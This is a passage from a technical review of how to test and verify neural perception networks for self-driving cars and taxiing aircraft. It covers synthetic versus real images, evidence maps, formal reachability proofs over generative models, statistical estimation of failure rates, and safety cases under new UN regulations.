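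The researchers then set the patch to encode the original network's answer in 60 new images. Both copies now agreed with the original equally well, so only the evidence maps could tell them apart, not a comparison of outputs. The copy that relied on the patch had 3.5 times as much evidence on the patch as expected by chance, compared with 0.7 times for the other copy. Its distance D from the original network was also about twice the other copy's. This shows that the measure can detect a network that gives the right answer for the wrong reason, at least for steering. A similar test did not work for the other two networks.

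The researchers also trained ten image generators and compared their output with real images, using 96 pairs from three drives. Some were trained to match the network's outputs or its evidence in addition to the target image. None matched the evidence significantly better than the plain generator. This contradicts the earlier paper, which reported an improvement. The earlier study adjusted only a generator's settings, while this one retrained the whole generator and used a stricter evaluation, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

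Three of the ten generators failed to reproduce the scene at all. Even so, the drivable-area network's outputs on their images agreed better with its outputs on the real images than its outputs on the plain generator's images did. One of the three also had the best score on the object-class measure for lane lines. Someone therefore still needs to look at the images, even when the scores for outputs or evidence are good.

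The result also depends on how the evidence maps are made. The researchers repeated part of the analysis with a simpler method, which marks the pixels the output is most sensitive to. For the drivable area, the two methods largely agreed on which pairs differed most, with a correlation of 0.87, but the correlation was only 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines.

In all, 426 of 2,880 comparisons (14.8%) combined a synthetic image that seemed faithful with a large mismatch in the evidence, barely more than the 13.5% expected if the two were unrelated. The three papers also leave open whether failures are less likely to carry over to real images when the evidence differs, which is the question that matters most to a tester. Safaei and colleagues recommend using a mismatch as a reason to examine a pair by hand, and not treating a match as proof that the test is sound. The check takes about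 one second per image and network, which is fast enough for that purpose.

### Gloved hands at a saw

Many test teams will care more about how far a network's score on synthetic images is from its score on real ones than about evidence maps. Bhardwaj, Vock and Steckhan (2026), in *Train, Test, Re-evaluate*, measured this difference for a network that detects an operator's hands at an industrial saw. They trained it on 6,507 real images from a fixed camera. For the synthetic test, a generator repainted the hands in 3,591 real images to add gloves, jewellery or tattoos and left the background unchanged.

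The scores below are mean average precision, which combines how many hands the network finds with how many of its boxes are correct. In the standard score, a box is correct if it overlaps the labelled one by at least 50%. The strict score is the average of the scores at minimum overlaps from 50% to 95%.

| Test images | Standard score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| 3,591 real images | 86.7 | 61.7 |
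| 3,591 synthetic images | 39.4 | 20.5 |
| 1,000 real images with gloves | 74.0 | 31.2 |

The network's standard score fell by 47.3 points on the synthetic images and 12.7 on real gloves, so the synthetic test overstated the loss by a factor of 3.7. Its strict score fell by 41.2 and 30.5 points, which reduces that factor to about 1.4. The network still found most of the real gloved hands but drew its boxes less accurately. The position of the box also matters for a saw that must stop before a hand reaches the blade, so the standard score alone would make the synthetic test look more misleading than it was.

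The comparison is also unmatched, because the real images contain no jewellery or tattoos, which may be harder for the network than gloves. A matched test would repaint bare hands with the same gloves operators wear in the real images.

Some of the synthetic failures may also come from wrong labels. The researchers kept the original boxes as labels, assuming that the repainted hand fills the same space. According to hand-tracking software, points on the hand moved by an average of 22% of the hand's size. Part of this is software error, because the software has trouble with covered hands. But where a hand really moved, the network's score could drop even if its box was correct.

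A similarity score for the whole image would not have revealed the problem. On a common scale where 1 means identical, the synthetic images scored 0.93 against the originals overall, but only 0.50 within the boxes around the hands. The unchanged background raised the overall score, so testers should compute such scores for the object that the network has to find.

Synthetic images that make a poor test can still be useful for training. When the researchers trained the network on real and synthetic images together and then briefly on real ones alone, its standard score on real gloves rose from 74.0 to 92.1. They repeated the training only three times, too few to rule out chance.

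### Whether failures recur on a moving car

Matched pairs compare one image at a time, but on the road, a small difference in one output changes how the car moves, which changes the next image. After a few seconds, a simulated drive and a real one may no longer show the same scene.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, studied this with a small model car on indoor tracks. The car had a camera and a depth sensor and had to stay in its lane and avoid obstacles. They compared four ways of running the same tests:

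| Test | Car | Sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle in the loop | Real | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with virtual obstacles added |
| Real test | Real | Real |

Lambertenghi and colleagues compared real-world tests of a car with three substitutes: full simulation, a real car with simulated sensor data, and mixed reality. Full simulation understated how much the car's behaviour varies in reality. Using a real car made the movements more realistic, but the simulated sensor data still caused problems. Mixed reality came closest to the real tests and was the only substitute that reproduced the real failures. Differences in what the car perceived affected its behaviour more than differences in how it responded to commands.

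This supports adding virtual pedestrians to real camera images where possible, instead of rendering the whole street. But the result comes from a model car with stationary obstacles and may not hold for a full-size car in city traffic. A virtual pedestrian also has to match the light and shadows of the real street, or the network may react to the mismatch.

There is even less evidence for world models, because Waymo's and Baidu's descriptions of their own products don't establish whether failures in generated scenes recur on the road. A team could test this by restaging a sample of generated scenes, including ones the car passed, with a real car on a closed track and recording the results in the same table used for image pairs.

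A check that takes less work is to start the world model from the first frames of a recorded drive and give it the recorded car's actions. The team could then compare the perception network's outputs on the generated and recorded frames for as long as both show the same scene. No comparison with recordings can cover scenes that nobody has recorded, so testers have to assume that the world model is about as faithful in those scenes.

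### What 235 studies measured

Research on the reality gap has concentrated on reducing it. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies published since 2018. Of these, 43.8% only try to reduce the gap, 32.3% both measure and reduce it, and 23.8% only measure it. Of the 103 studies that only try to reduce it, 15 contain no substantive evaluation of whether the method works.

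Most studies also measure only one part of the problem. The reviewers sorted the measurements into four families: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies (26%) use more than one family. Nine of these use at least three, and three use all four.

A study that measures only image quality can't show whether better images change the result of a test. Better images may not affect the car's behaviour, while a small timing error can determine whether the car brakes soon enough. A study that uses several families of measures may still report them side by side without tracing how a difference in the images changes the test result. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine from their data how many studies trace this.

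Using several simulators doesn't solve the problem either, because two simulators can give the same wrong result, particularly if they share the same simplifications. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for new collections of paired simulated and physical tests that report all four combinations of pass and fail. They also want the collections to separate routine scenes from those close to the limit for passing, where a small difference between simulation and reality is most likely to change the result.

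## Proving properties over a modelled input space

Testing a network on synthetic images checks its behaviour only on those images, even if it treats them exactly like real ones. A proof can cover every input in a region, including the walking speeds between those in SMIRK's grid, but it needs a mathematical definition of the region.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of a requirement about "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead". Nobody can define that set, but it is possible to define the set of images that a particular generator can produce for a car 5 m ahead.

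### Putting a generator in front of the network

The generator G takes a state s, such as the distance to the car ahead, and a latent vector z for everything else that varies. Its output is an image, which is the input of the network N. Testers can therefore join the two into one larger network whose only inputs are s and z. The requirement becomes

∀s ∈ S, ∀z ∈ Z: Φ(s, N(G(s, z)))

S and Z are boxes, so each number in s and z has a lower and an upper limit. Φ is the property the output should have. CAMUS has the same form, with a simulator in place of G. A trained generator consists of the same kinds of operations as the network under test, so verification software made for neural networks can analyse both together.

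The verifier calculates with ranges instead of single values. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.5 + 0.1s + 0.02z, with s between 1 and 2 and z between −1 and 1. Its brightness then lies between 0.58 and 0.72. If the network multiplies this by 10, its output lies between 5.8 and 7.2 for every s and z in those ranges. The verifier repeats this calculation layer by layer.

The resulting bounds are always valid but often too wide. Suppose one pixel has brightness s, another has brightness 1 − s, and the network adds them. The sum is always 1. But if s lies between 0 and 1 and the verifier bounds each pixel separately, it gets a range from 0 to 2. The verifier then can't confirm that the output stays below 1.5, even though the output is always 1. So checking a box can produce a proof, a counterexample or no answer. Splitting the box into smaller ones tightens the bounds but takes more computing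 time.

### Keeping an aircraft on a runway

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to a small aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A camera on the wing films the runway. From each image, a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the error in its heading, and a fixed rule turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

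The researchers reduced the original images from 200 × 360 colour pixels (216,000 numbers) to 8 × 16 grey pixels (128 numbers). Cai and colleagues list this reduction among the simplifications that made the proof feasible. The steering network takes these small images as input, so the proof applies to the network as built, but this network is far simpler than one that reads full camera images.

Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a conditional GAN that takes the aircraft's position and heading and two latent numbers as input. They trained it on 10,000 flight simulator images covering 200 m of one runway. Most verifiers couldn't handle the GAN's layers, so the researchers trained a smaller, plainer network to imitate its images. They had tried training the small network directly as a GAN, but this led to mode collapse, and the network seemed to generate only the gaps between the dashes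 of the centre line.

The proof then had four steps:

1. Divide the positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 cm by half a degree.
2. For each cell, bound the steering angle over every state in the cell and every latent vector in the box.
3. Use these bounds to find every cell the aircraft could be in after the next time step.
4. Mark all cells that lie off the runway. Then mark every cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked one, and repeat until nothing changes.

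From any unmarked cell, the aircraft is certain to stay on the runway, as long as the images come from the generator. The unmarked cells included every position on the runway with a reasonably small heading error. The marked cells on the runway were near an edge, with the aircraft pointing outwards. A second analysis showed that, from any position on the runway with a heading error of up to 10°, the aircraft reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

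Cai and colleagues later repeated this second analysis with tighter bounds. The final region shrank from 661 cells to 240, so most of the larger region came from loose bounds rather than the aircraft's movements.

### Stopping for an obstacle

Cai and colleagues also introduced a harder benchmark, in which a car must brake for a stationary vehicle. It uses images of 32 × 32 pixels and a state space of distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, which they divided into 10,000 cells.

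Bounding one time step at a time did not prove any of these cells safe, even for a car almost 60 m away moving at 0.3 metres per second. At that speed, the car moves 1.5 cm per step, which is enough to enter the next cell if it starts at the edge of its 60 cm cell. The method then counts the whole of the next cell as reachable, including its far edge, so one more step reaches the cell after that. Within about 100 steps, the method can no longer rule out a collision.

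Treating three steps as one large network reduced this error but still left 3,868 cells unresolved. When the car updated its braking command half as often, the unresolved share fell from 38.7% to 7.4%, although the braking got slightly worse. Cells were therefore left unresolved mostly because of a weakness in the analysis.

In September 2026, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, resolved every cell of the grey-image benchmark. Their procedure tries several analyses on each cell until one settles it:

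1. Simulate thousands of random starts. If one ends in a collision, the cell is unsafe.
2. Bound the car's movement step by step and check that it stops in time.
3. Split the cell into smaller pieces and tighten the bounds.
4. Bound several steps at once.
5. Work backwards from a collision to find the states that could lead to one, and show that the car cannot be in any of them.

| Images and generator | Analysis | Proved safe | Collision found | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
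|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Working backwards settled 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells in the grey benchmark. The colour version is 82% resolved, and the researchers have not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 open cells. They estimate that finishing it would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

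The colour version replaces the benchmark's distance-reading network with a simpler one that is easier to verify. In about 10 GPU-hours, the procedure proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network and 10 with one of the original type and size. But the simpler network's average distance error was 38 cm, compared with 17 cm for the other. For now, a designer who wants a proof may have to accept a less accurate network.

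The computation required also rises steeply with the number of quantities in the state. If a braking benchmark for pedestrians added their sideways position and walking speed, with 100 divisions each, it would have 100 million cells. At the grey benchmark's average of 0.1 GPU-hours per cell, that would take 10 million GPU-hours.

### Sun height instead of noise

The GAN in the grey benchmark takes four latent numbers, each between −0.01 and 0.01. The proof covers every image the GAN generates from that range, but nobody can tell which light or weather conditions those images include. Wider limits might add rainy scenes, or they might add only distorted images. In the taxiing study, Katz and colleagues reduced the limits from 1 to 0.8 because latent vectors near the edge often produced images with artefacts.

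The world model that Akinwande and colleagues built for the colour benchmark has one latent number, the height of the sun, which ranges from 0° at the horizon to 90° overhead. The state determines the layout of the scene, and the sun's height changes how the scene looks. A proof over this range covers every sun height in it, as the model renders it. Because the latent number is a physical quantity and not a noise value, the car's makers can compare its range with their operational design domain (ODD) and see immediately that the model leaves out night and doesn't vary the rain.

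The proof also allows the sun's height to change by any amount between consecutive frames. This makes the requirement stricter than necessary, so it doesn't weaken the result for the safe cells.

Noise also makes proofs harder. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a latent number without physical meaning needs wide limits, which allow images that the camera would never record. Their world model has no latent numbers and produces exactly one image per state. On four control tasks, its bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than those from a GAN.

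Narrow bounds can also result from a generator leaving out real images. A generator with one image per state omits all variation in light, weather and the look of the vehicle ahead. Any loss of variety makes a proof easier, whether or not the lost images could occur in reality. The small network that drew only gaps in the centre line would probably have been easier to verify too.

### Related designs

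*Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems* (Serrano, Sylla and Warren, 2020) describes an earlier method with physical inputs, tested on a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marking. Serrano, Sylla and Warren trained a decoder to draw a 16 × 16 image from the car's true distance and angle. The network's estimate had to be within 25 cm of the true distance. In 208 hours, the verifier proved 218 of 400 cells correct, found counterexamples in 56 and gave no answer for 126.

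A second experiment added random breaks to the marking and used a conditional VAE to learn a latent number that represents them. This method can therefore combine physical quantities with learned ones when nobody knows how to describe some of the variation.

*Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, by Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, presents DFV, a method that can be used when physical labels aren't available because it needs only unlabelled images. DFV trains a VAE on the images and attaches its decoder to the front of the network under test. The requirement then applies to every latent vector whose components all lie between −c and c. One requirement for a clothing classifier was that if it labels an image "sneaker", it must rank "sandal" above "shirt".

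The tools mostly found counterexamples that looked like noise until the decoder was added. Many then resembled clothes, and a score for similarity to the training data rose from under 0.1 to over 0.6. One verifier also completed 25 proofs, counting repeated runs, that had not been possible over the whole input space. But the verifiers couldn't handle a larger network that steers a drone, so Toledo and colleagues could only search that network for failures.

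A given limit c also covers a smaller share of the latent vectors as the number of latent numbers grows. A box of three standard deviations contains 99.5% of the vectors that a standard normal distribution produces when there are two latent numbers, but only 25% when there are 512, as in the drone models.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) did not use a generator in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*. They studied an Audi network that turns a camera image directly into the next point for the car to drive to. One requirement was that the network must never suggest steering far left when the road bends right. To define "bends right", they trained a small classifier on the values in one of the network's last layers. The verifier then looked for any combination of those values that the classifier would label "bends right" and the network would turn into "far left".

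To exclude impossible combinations, the researchers allowed only values within the ranges that occurred on the training images. The proof therefore requires a monitor in the car that warns when a value leaves its range. With this restriction, they proved the requirement about steering far left, but they couldn't prove that the network never suggests going straight on a right-hand bend. For some conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the classifier was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, probably because the network had already discarded that information.

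The classifier's mistakes weaken the guarantee. If γ is the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the classifier misses it, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ. Suppose 10% of images show such a bend and the classifier misses 2% of those. Then γ is 0.2%, and the guarantee holds with probability 99.8%, but the proof doesn't cover one in 50 of the images with a bend. For a rare condition, 1 − γ can be close to 100% even if the classifier misses most cases, so testers should also report the fraction of those cases it misses.

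### From the generator's images to the camera's

To use such a proof in the real world, someone has to argue as follows:

1. The system is safe for every image the generator can produce.
2. The generator can produce every image the camera will record, or one close enough to have the same effect.
3. Therefore the real system is safe.

The proof establishes the first statement, with some conditions. Akinwande and colleagues don't guarantee that rounding errors in their software are harmless. Their proof also relies on a model of the car in which full braking always slows it at 7.93 m/s². From 20 m/s, it stops in about 25 m. If a wet road reduced the deceleration to 5 m/s², the car would need 40 m and could crash from a state in the "proved safe" column, even with perfect perception.

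The second statement is empirical, so no proof about the generator can establish it. In the taxiing study, Katz and colleagues calculated how far each training image was from the closest image the generator could produce. In the worst match, the runway's edge line was at a slightly wrong angle. They also simulated taxiing from nine starting positions, and the paths looked similar with simulator images and with generated ones. This is good evidence that the generator learned its training data, but the distances were measured only for training images, which all came from one stretch of a simulated runway.

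Akinwande and colleagues compared their generator's images with frames from drives it had not been trained on. The typical error was about 30 of 255 brightness levels for the colour world model and 49 for the older GAN. The comparison somewhat favours the world model, because it received each frame's true sun height while the GAN's latent numbers stayed at the middle of their range. These frames also came from a simulator, so the comparison shows how closely the generator matches the simulator. How closely the simulator matches a real camera needs the same checks as for any other synthetic image.

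Checking a sample of real images cannot establish a claim about every image. Suppose testers photograph 1,000 independent scenes and the generator can match all of them closely enough. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.3% of real images could still have no match. The braking benchmark follows the car for up to 238 frames. If unmatched frames occurred independently at that rate, about half of all 238-frame drives would contain at least one. An unmatched frame might do no harm, but the proof would not cover a drive that contained one.

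*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) discusses the same problem for generators that learn realistic changes to images, an approach from *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022). It recommends that people check both what the generator has learned and the counterexamples the verifier finds.

Testers can also replace the claim about images with a weaker one about commands. Geng, Li and colleagues point out that a generator's images need to match the camera's only in the features that affect the controller. In a step-by-step proof like the one for taxiing, the verifier computes a range of steering angles for each cell. Testers can photograph the runway from a known position and check whether the network's command for the photograph falls within the range for that cell. If a command falls outside the range, the proof fails for that cell,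 however realistic the generated images look. If all the commands fall within their ranges, the claim is still statistical, but it is about the steering commands that control the aircraft.

In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) bound the network's errors using recorded drives instead of a generator, partly because they doubt that a generator is a valid substitute for the real environment. In the simplest version, testers take the largest error from each of 99 drives and sort these errors from smallest to largest. The largest error on a new drive of the same kind will be at or below the 95th value with a probability of at least 95%. The proof then covers every error up to that bound. This guarantee is weaker than one that holds for every image, but it is based on recordings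 of the system itself.

### What a counterexample is worth

A counterexample, unlike a proof, can be useful even if the generator covers real images poorly, because testers only have to check that the counterexample image could occur in practice.

Physical inputs make this check much easier. In the lane-marking experiment, Serrano and colleagues found that failures clustered close to the marking at some angles and almost 3 m away at others. Each counterexample gives an exact distance and angle, so an engineer can park a real car there and take a photograph. If the network also fails on the photograph, the failure is real and does not depend on the generator. Otherwise, the counterexample may have been a false alarm. Testers cannot recreate a noise value on a road, so when a failure depends on one, they can only judge whether the image looks plausible.

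Some counterexamples are correct but have nothing to do with perception. At the braking benchmark's maximum deceleration, a car at 30 m/s needs about 57 m to stop, so no network could prevent a collision from 40 m away. By the same calculation, roughly 3,300 of the 10,000 cells contain states from which even immediate full braking is too late. The analysis of the grey benchmark found collisions in 3,464 cells. That leaves about 150 in which the car could always have stopped but sometimes didn't. Engineers looking for faults in the network or its braking policy should start with those.

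## Combining real and synthetic tests in one safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides that conclusion into claims and gives evidence for each. Recordings, rendered scenes, generated images and proofs can all be used in one safety case, but they support different claims. Testers therefore start with the risk they are allowed to accept, work out what the network must achieve, and then choose their images.

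### From a risk target to a miss rate

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives an example from aviation. A network detects the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas of an airport, and the system warns the pilots if they taxi towards one. The pilots are also watching for signs, so a failure of the warning counts as minor, and aviation guidance allows one such failure per 1,000 flight hours. The safety assessment allows missed signs to cause 4 failures in 10,000 flights. An aircraft approaches two signs per flight on average, so the limit for each approach is 2 in 10,000.

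The network gets 12 images during an approach, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more. If p is the miss rate per image and the misses are independent, then

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7 to 12

This equals 2 in 10,000 when p is 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin and calculates that about 26,400 independent test images are enough to measure the miss rate to within half that margin with 99.9% confidence.

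But successive images of the same sign are not independent. Suppose the network misses one sign in ten in all 12 images and detects the others in every image. Its miss rate per image is still 10%, but it also misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit. Pai accepts this dependence and uses the formula only to set the requirement, not to verify it. To verify the limit per sign, testers have to run whole approaches, and by the 3/n rule they need 15,000 independent approaches without a failure.

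The same steps work for the emergency-braking car, with invented numbers. Suppose drivers fail to react to a pedestrian in the car's path once per 500,000 km, and the makers accept one collision per 50 million km from failed emergency braking. The system may then fail in at most one such encounter in 100. If the makers allot half of this limit to perception and half to the radar, brakes and other software, perception may fail in at most 0.5% of encounters. Showing this takes 600 independent encounters without a failure.

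If the car takes ten images while it can still stop, and brakes when the network finds the pedestrian in at least six, a miss rate of 12.8% per image would be low enough, provided misses were independent. Misses are not independent, so the makers might keep SMIRK's stricter limit of 7% per image and also test whole encounters.

### Deciding what to spend real images on

Only real recordings can show how often the network fails in ordinary use, how long its runs of misses last, and whether the street contains things that nobody listed. Measuring the reality gap also requires real images.

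Synthetic images are better for rare combinations of listed conditions and for searches that need thousands of attempts. A team that has rendered 5,000 images of pedestrians on wet nights needs only enough real images to check the rendered results. It should choose the real images at random before looking at the synthetic results.

### Correcting many synthetic tests with a few real ones

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines many cheap predictions with a few real measurements. Here the predictions are synthetic test results. The estimated failure rate is the mean over many synthetic tests plus the mean difference between real and synthetic results on the pairs:

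θ̂ = (1/N) Σ sⱼ + (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − sᵢ)

There are N synthetic tests without a partner and n pairs. Each s is 1 if the network fails on the synthetic image and 0 otherwise, and each r is the same for the real image. If the synthetic images are too hard, the second term is negative and lowers the estimate. The variance is

Var(θ̂) = Var(s)/N + Var(r − s)/n

Suppose a network fails on 4% of 10,000 synthetic tests, and the testers also have 200 pairs of real and synthetic images. The network fails on six of the 200 real images, so the real tests alone give a failure rate of 3.0% with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. Whether the synthetic tests improve this estimate depends on how often the two results in a pair disagree.

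| | Three pairs disagree | Eight pairs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on both images | 5 | 4 |
| Fails only on the synthetic image | 2 | 6 |
| Fails only on the real image | 1 | 2 |
| Mean difference | −0.5 points | −2.0 points |
| Combined estimate | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Standard error | 0.9 points | 1.4 points |

The synthetic tests help when there are three disagreements, but with eight, the combined estimate is less precise than the estimate from the 200 real tests alone, despite the 10,000 extra tests.

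More synthetic tests would hardly change this. In the better case, going from 10,000 to a million lowers the standard error only from 0.89 to 0.87 points, while doubling the pairs to 400 lowers it to 0.64. When failures are rare, Var(r − s) is roughly the share of pairs that disagree, and Var(r) is roughly the real failure rate. The method therefore helps only if there are fewer disagreeing pairs than real failures. Testers can check this with a small pilot before they run a large simulation.

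Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, avoid the loss in the second case by multiplying every synthetic result by a weight β:

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − βsᵢ) + (β/N) Σ sⱼ

The best weight is β = N/(N + n) · Cov(r, s)/Var(s). It approaches zero when the synthetic results are uncorrelated with the real ones, and the estimate then relies on the real tests alone. With eight disagreements, the weight is about 0.38. The estimate becomes 2.6% with a standard error of 1.05 points, slightly smaller than with real tests alone. In practice, testers have to estimate the weight from the pairs, which adds some error.

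### What the method assumes

The pairs and the extra synthetic scenes must be independent samples from the conditions in which the car will operate. If the synthetic set contains too many wet nights, the testers have to apply the method to each condition separately and weight the results by each condition's share of real driving.

Each pair must also use the same scene and the same network. For recorded drives rebuilt in a simulator, Safaei and colleagues require the viewpoint, sequence and frame to match as far as the data allow, and the network's weights and preprocessing to stay unchanged. If a pair is badly aligned, the network's outputs can differ because a pedestrian is in a different place, which makes the simulator look worse than it is.

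The standard errors above are unreliable for small counts. If none of the 200 pairs disagreed, the formula would give a standard error of 0.2 points, but by the 3/n rule up to 1.5% of all pairs could still disagree. A cruder but safer upper bound on the real failure rate is the synthetic failure rate plus the rate of false confidence, because every failure on a real image either also occurs on the synthetic image or is a case of false confidence. With one case of false confidence in 200 pairs, the 95% upper bound is 6.9%, just inside the 7% limit. With two cases, it is 7.7% and the network fails the requirement.

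In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) use confidence intervals that are valid for any number of tests. They also tried the weighted method from *Sim2Val*, using one simulator in place of reality. As they added simulations, the weighted method's intervals could contain the true value less often than they should.

### How many real tests this has saved

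Most of the evidence comes from robots. Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items, using 60 paired trials and hundreds or thousands of extra simulations. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, used 20 real trials at a time for two robot controllers. Luo and colleagues also tested a car, measuring its distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, and a four-legged robot that follows speed commands.

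| Study and task | Paired real tests | Correlation between real and simulated results | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badithela and colleagues, arm trained on one object | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% of real trials saved |
| Same study, arm trained on seven objects | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% saved |
| Same arm, without the hardest starting position | 60 | −0.05 | None saved |
| Luo and colleagues, car at intersections | 138 | 0.995 | Same precision as 807 real tests |
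| Same study, four-legged robot | 200 | 0.07 | Almost none saved |
| Xu and colleagues, first controller | 20 | Not reported | Standard deviation of estimates fell from 11.5 to 2.6 points |
| Same study, second controller | 20 | Not reported | Fell from 5.8 to 2.9 points |

The savings range from nothing to 83% and increase with the correlation. For the first robot arm, the method beat real tests alone after only 100 extra simulations, and adding more brought it close to a limit set by the 60 pairs. Xu and colleagues calculated each standard deviation from only three sets of trials, which weakens their otherwise impressive results.

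None of these studies estimated a rare failure. The robots in the study by Xu and colleagues succeeded about two thirds of the time, and every test of the car measured its distance to other vehicles. A pedestrian detector that fails once in 1,000 images gives far less information per pair, so savings like those at the intersections are unlikely.

Pairs aren't always available. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict test results from a scene, using data from simulators, other regions or earlier versions of the system. The prediction replaces the synthetic result, and a few tests of the current system correct its average error. This reduced the variance by 15% to 20% when a driving system trained in the United States moved to Germany. With results from five earlier versions of a system, the reduction was 38.4%, though that experiment used a more detailed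 simulation in place of real tests. The second network's training data may come from anywhere, but every sample in the final estimate must come from the conditions in which the system will be used.

For scenes with no real images, *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) widens the interval from synthetic data by the gaps between synthetic and real results found on earlier tasks. If testers have measured this gap accurately for 19 conditions, the gap for a twentieth is no larger than the largest of these with 95% probability. This holds only if any of the 20 conditions could equally well have been the one without real images. That is hard to argue when the images are missing because the scene is rare and dangerous, as with overturned lorries.

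### Betting on the next real test

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) describes a method that needs neither pairs nor a realistic simulator. Before each real test, a group of simulators predicts whether the result will be above or below the running average. The method stakes part of an imaginary fortune on that prediction, staking more when the predicted difference is large and the uncertainty is small. Simulators that predict well gain influence over later bets. The final estimate is the average of the real results, weighted by the stakes.

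The weights can reduce the variance of the estimate but can also bias it. The method beats a plain average only if the reduction in variance is larger than the square of the bias. Testers can't calculate either in advance, but they can watch the fortune. If the simulators have no predictive value, the fortune has at most a 5% chance of ending at 20 times its starting size or more. A growing fortune is therefore evidence that the simulators have predictive value, although it doesn't give the probability that the estimate is better than a plain average.

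In a real test, a robot arm moved a bucket to a target and cameras measured how far off it was. Most groups of simulators gave a smaller error than the plain average, particularly in later rounds, but a deliberately skewed group didn't help. Mahboob and colleagues don't report how many real tests the method saved. Their 90 comparisons used overlapping stretches of the same 119 trials, so they provide much less evidence than 90 independent results would. For now, the method is better suited to checking whether a simulator is informative than to supporting a limit in a safety case.

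### Simulating perception errors instead of images

A missed object matters only if the car then fails to brake in time. To find out how often that happens, testers can replace the network with a perception error model, a small model that takes a scene description and returns the probability that the network detects the object. They estimate these probabilities from real images and use a simulator only for the movements, so they don't need to render the scene.

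In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling of Perception Error Models*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) trained such a model on a detector's results for 37,498 obstacles in KITTI photographs. The model's inputs are the obstacle's type, position and rotation, and how much of it is hidden. They then simulated a car following 15 m behind another at 70 km/h until the car in front stopped abruptly.

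Collisions were so rare that ordinary sampling produced none in 10,000 runs. The researchers therefore used importance sampling, which makes failures more common and then corrects for the change. For example, if a car crashes only when it misses three images in a row, each with a probability of 1%, the true crash rate is one in a million. If the simulation raises the miss rate to 50%, one run in eight ends in a crash. Each crash is then given a weight of (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 in a million, so the average over all runs is again one in a million.

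With a miss rate that adapted to the distance between the cars, 52 of 100 runs ended in a collision, and the estimated collision probability was 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. A cruder scheme produced 77 collisions in 100 runs, but its estimate was 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ because it mostly found extremely unlikely ways to crash. That estimate was wrong by more than 30 orders of magnitude, but its standard error was also tiny, so a reader could not have detected the problem from the standard error.

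Even the better estimate depends on the error model. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their model can't produce false detections and that its inputs leave out weather, time of day and reflections. Given the scene, the model also draws each image's result independently. If a detector misses 1% of images independently, it misses 20 in a row with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. If those 1% are all images of the same dark van, which it always misses, the probability could be close to 1%. Testers should therefore compare runs of misses in simulation with those in recorded clips before they use the estimate.

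### What rules ask of tests and simulators

The United Nations adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). One is a regulation for approving vehicles, listed as number 185 by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. The other, a global technical regulation, requires virtual, track and real-world testing, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), so simulation alone is not enough.

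Manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria, UN News (2026) reports. The draft regulation applied these criteria to track and road tests as well as simulators, and required a safety case with claims, arguments and supporting evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. In March 2026, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers therefore have to justify their own test sets.

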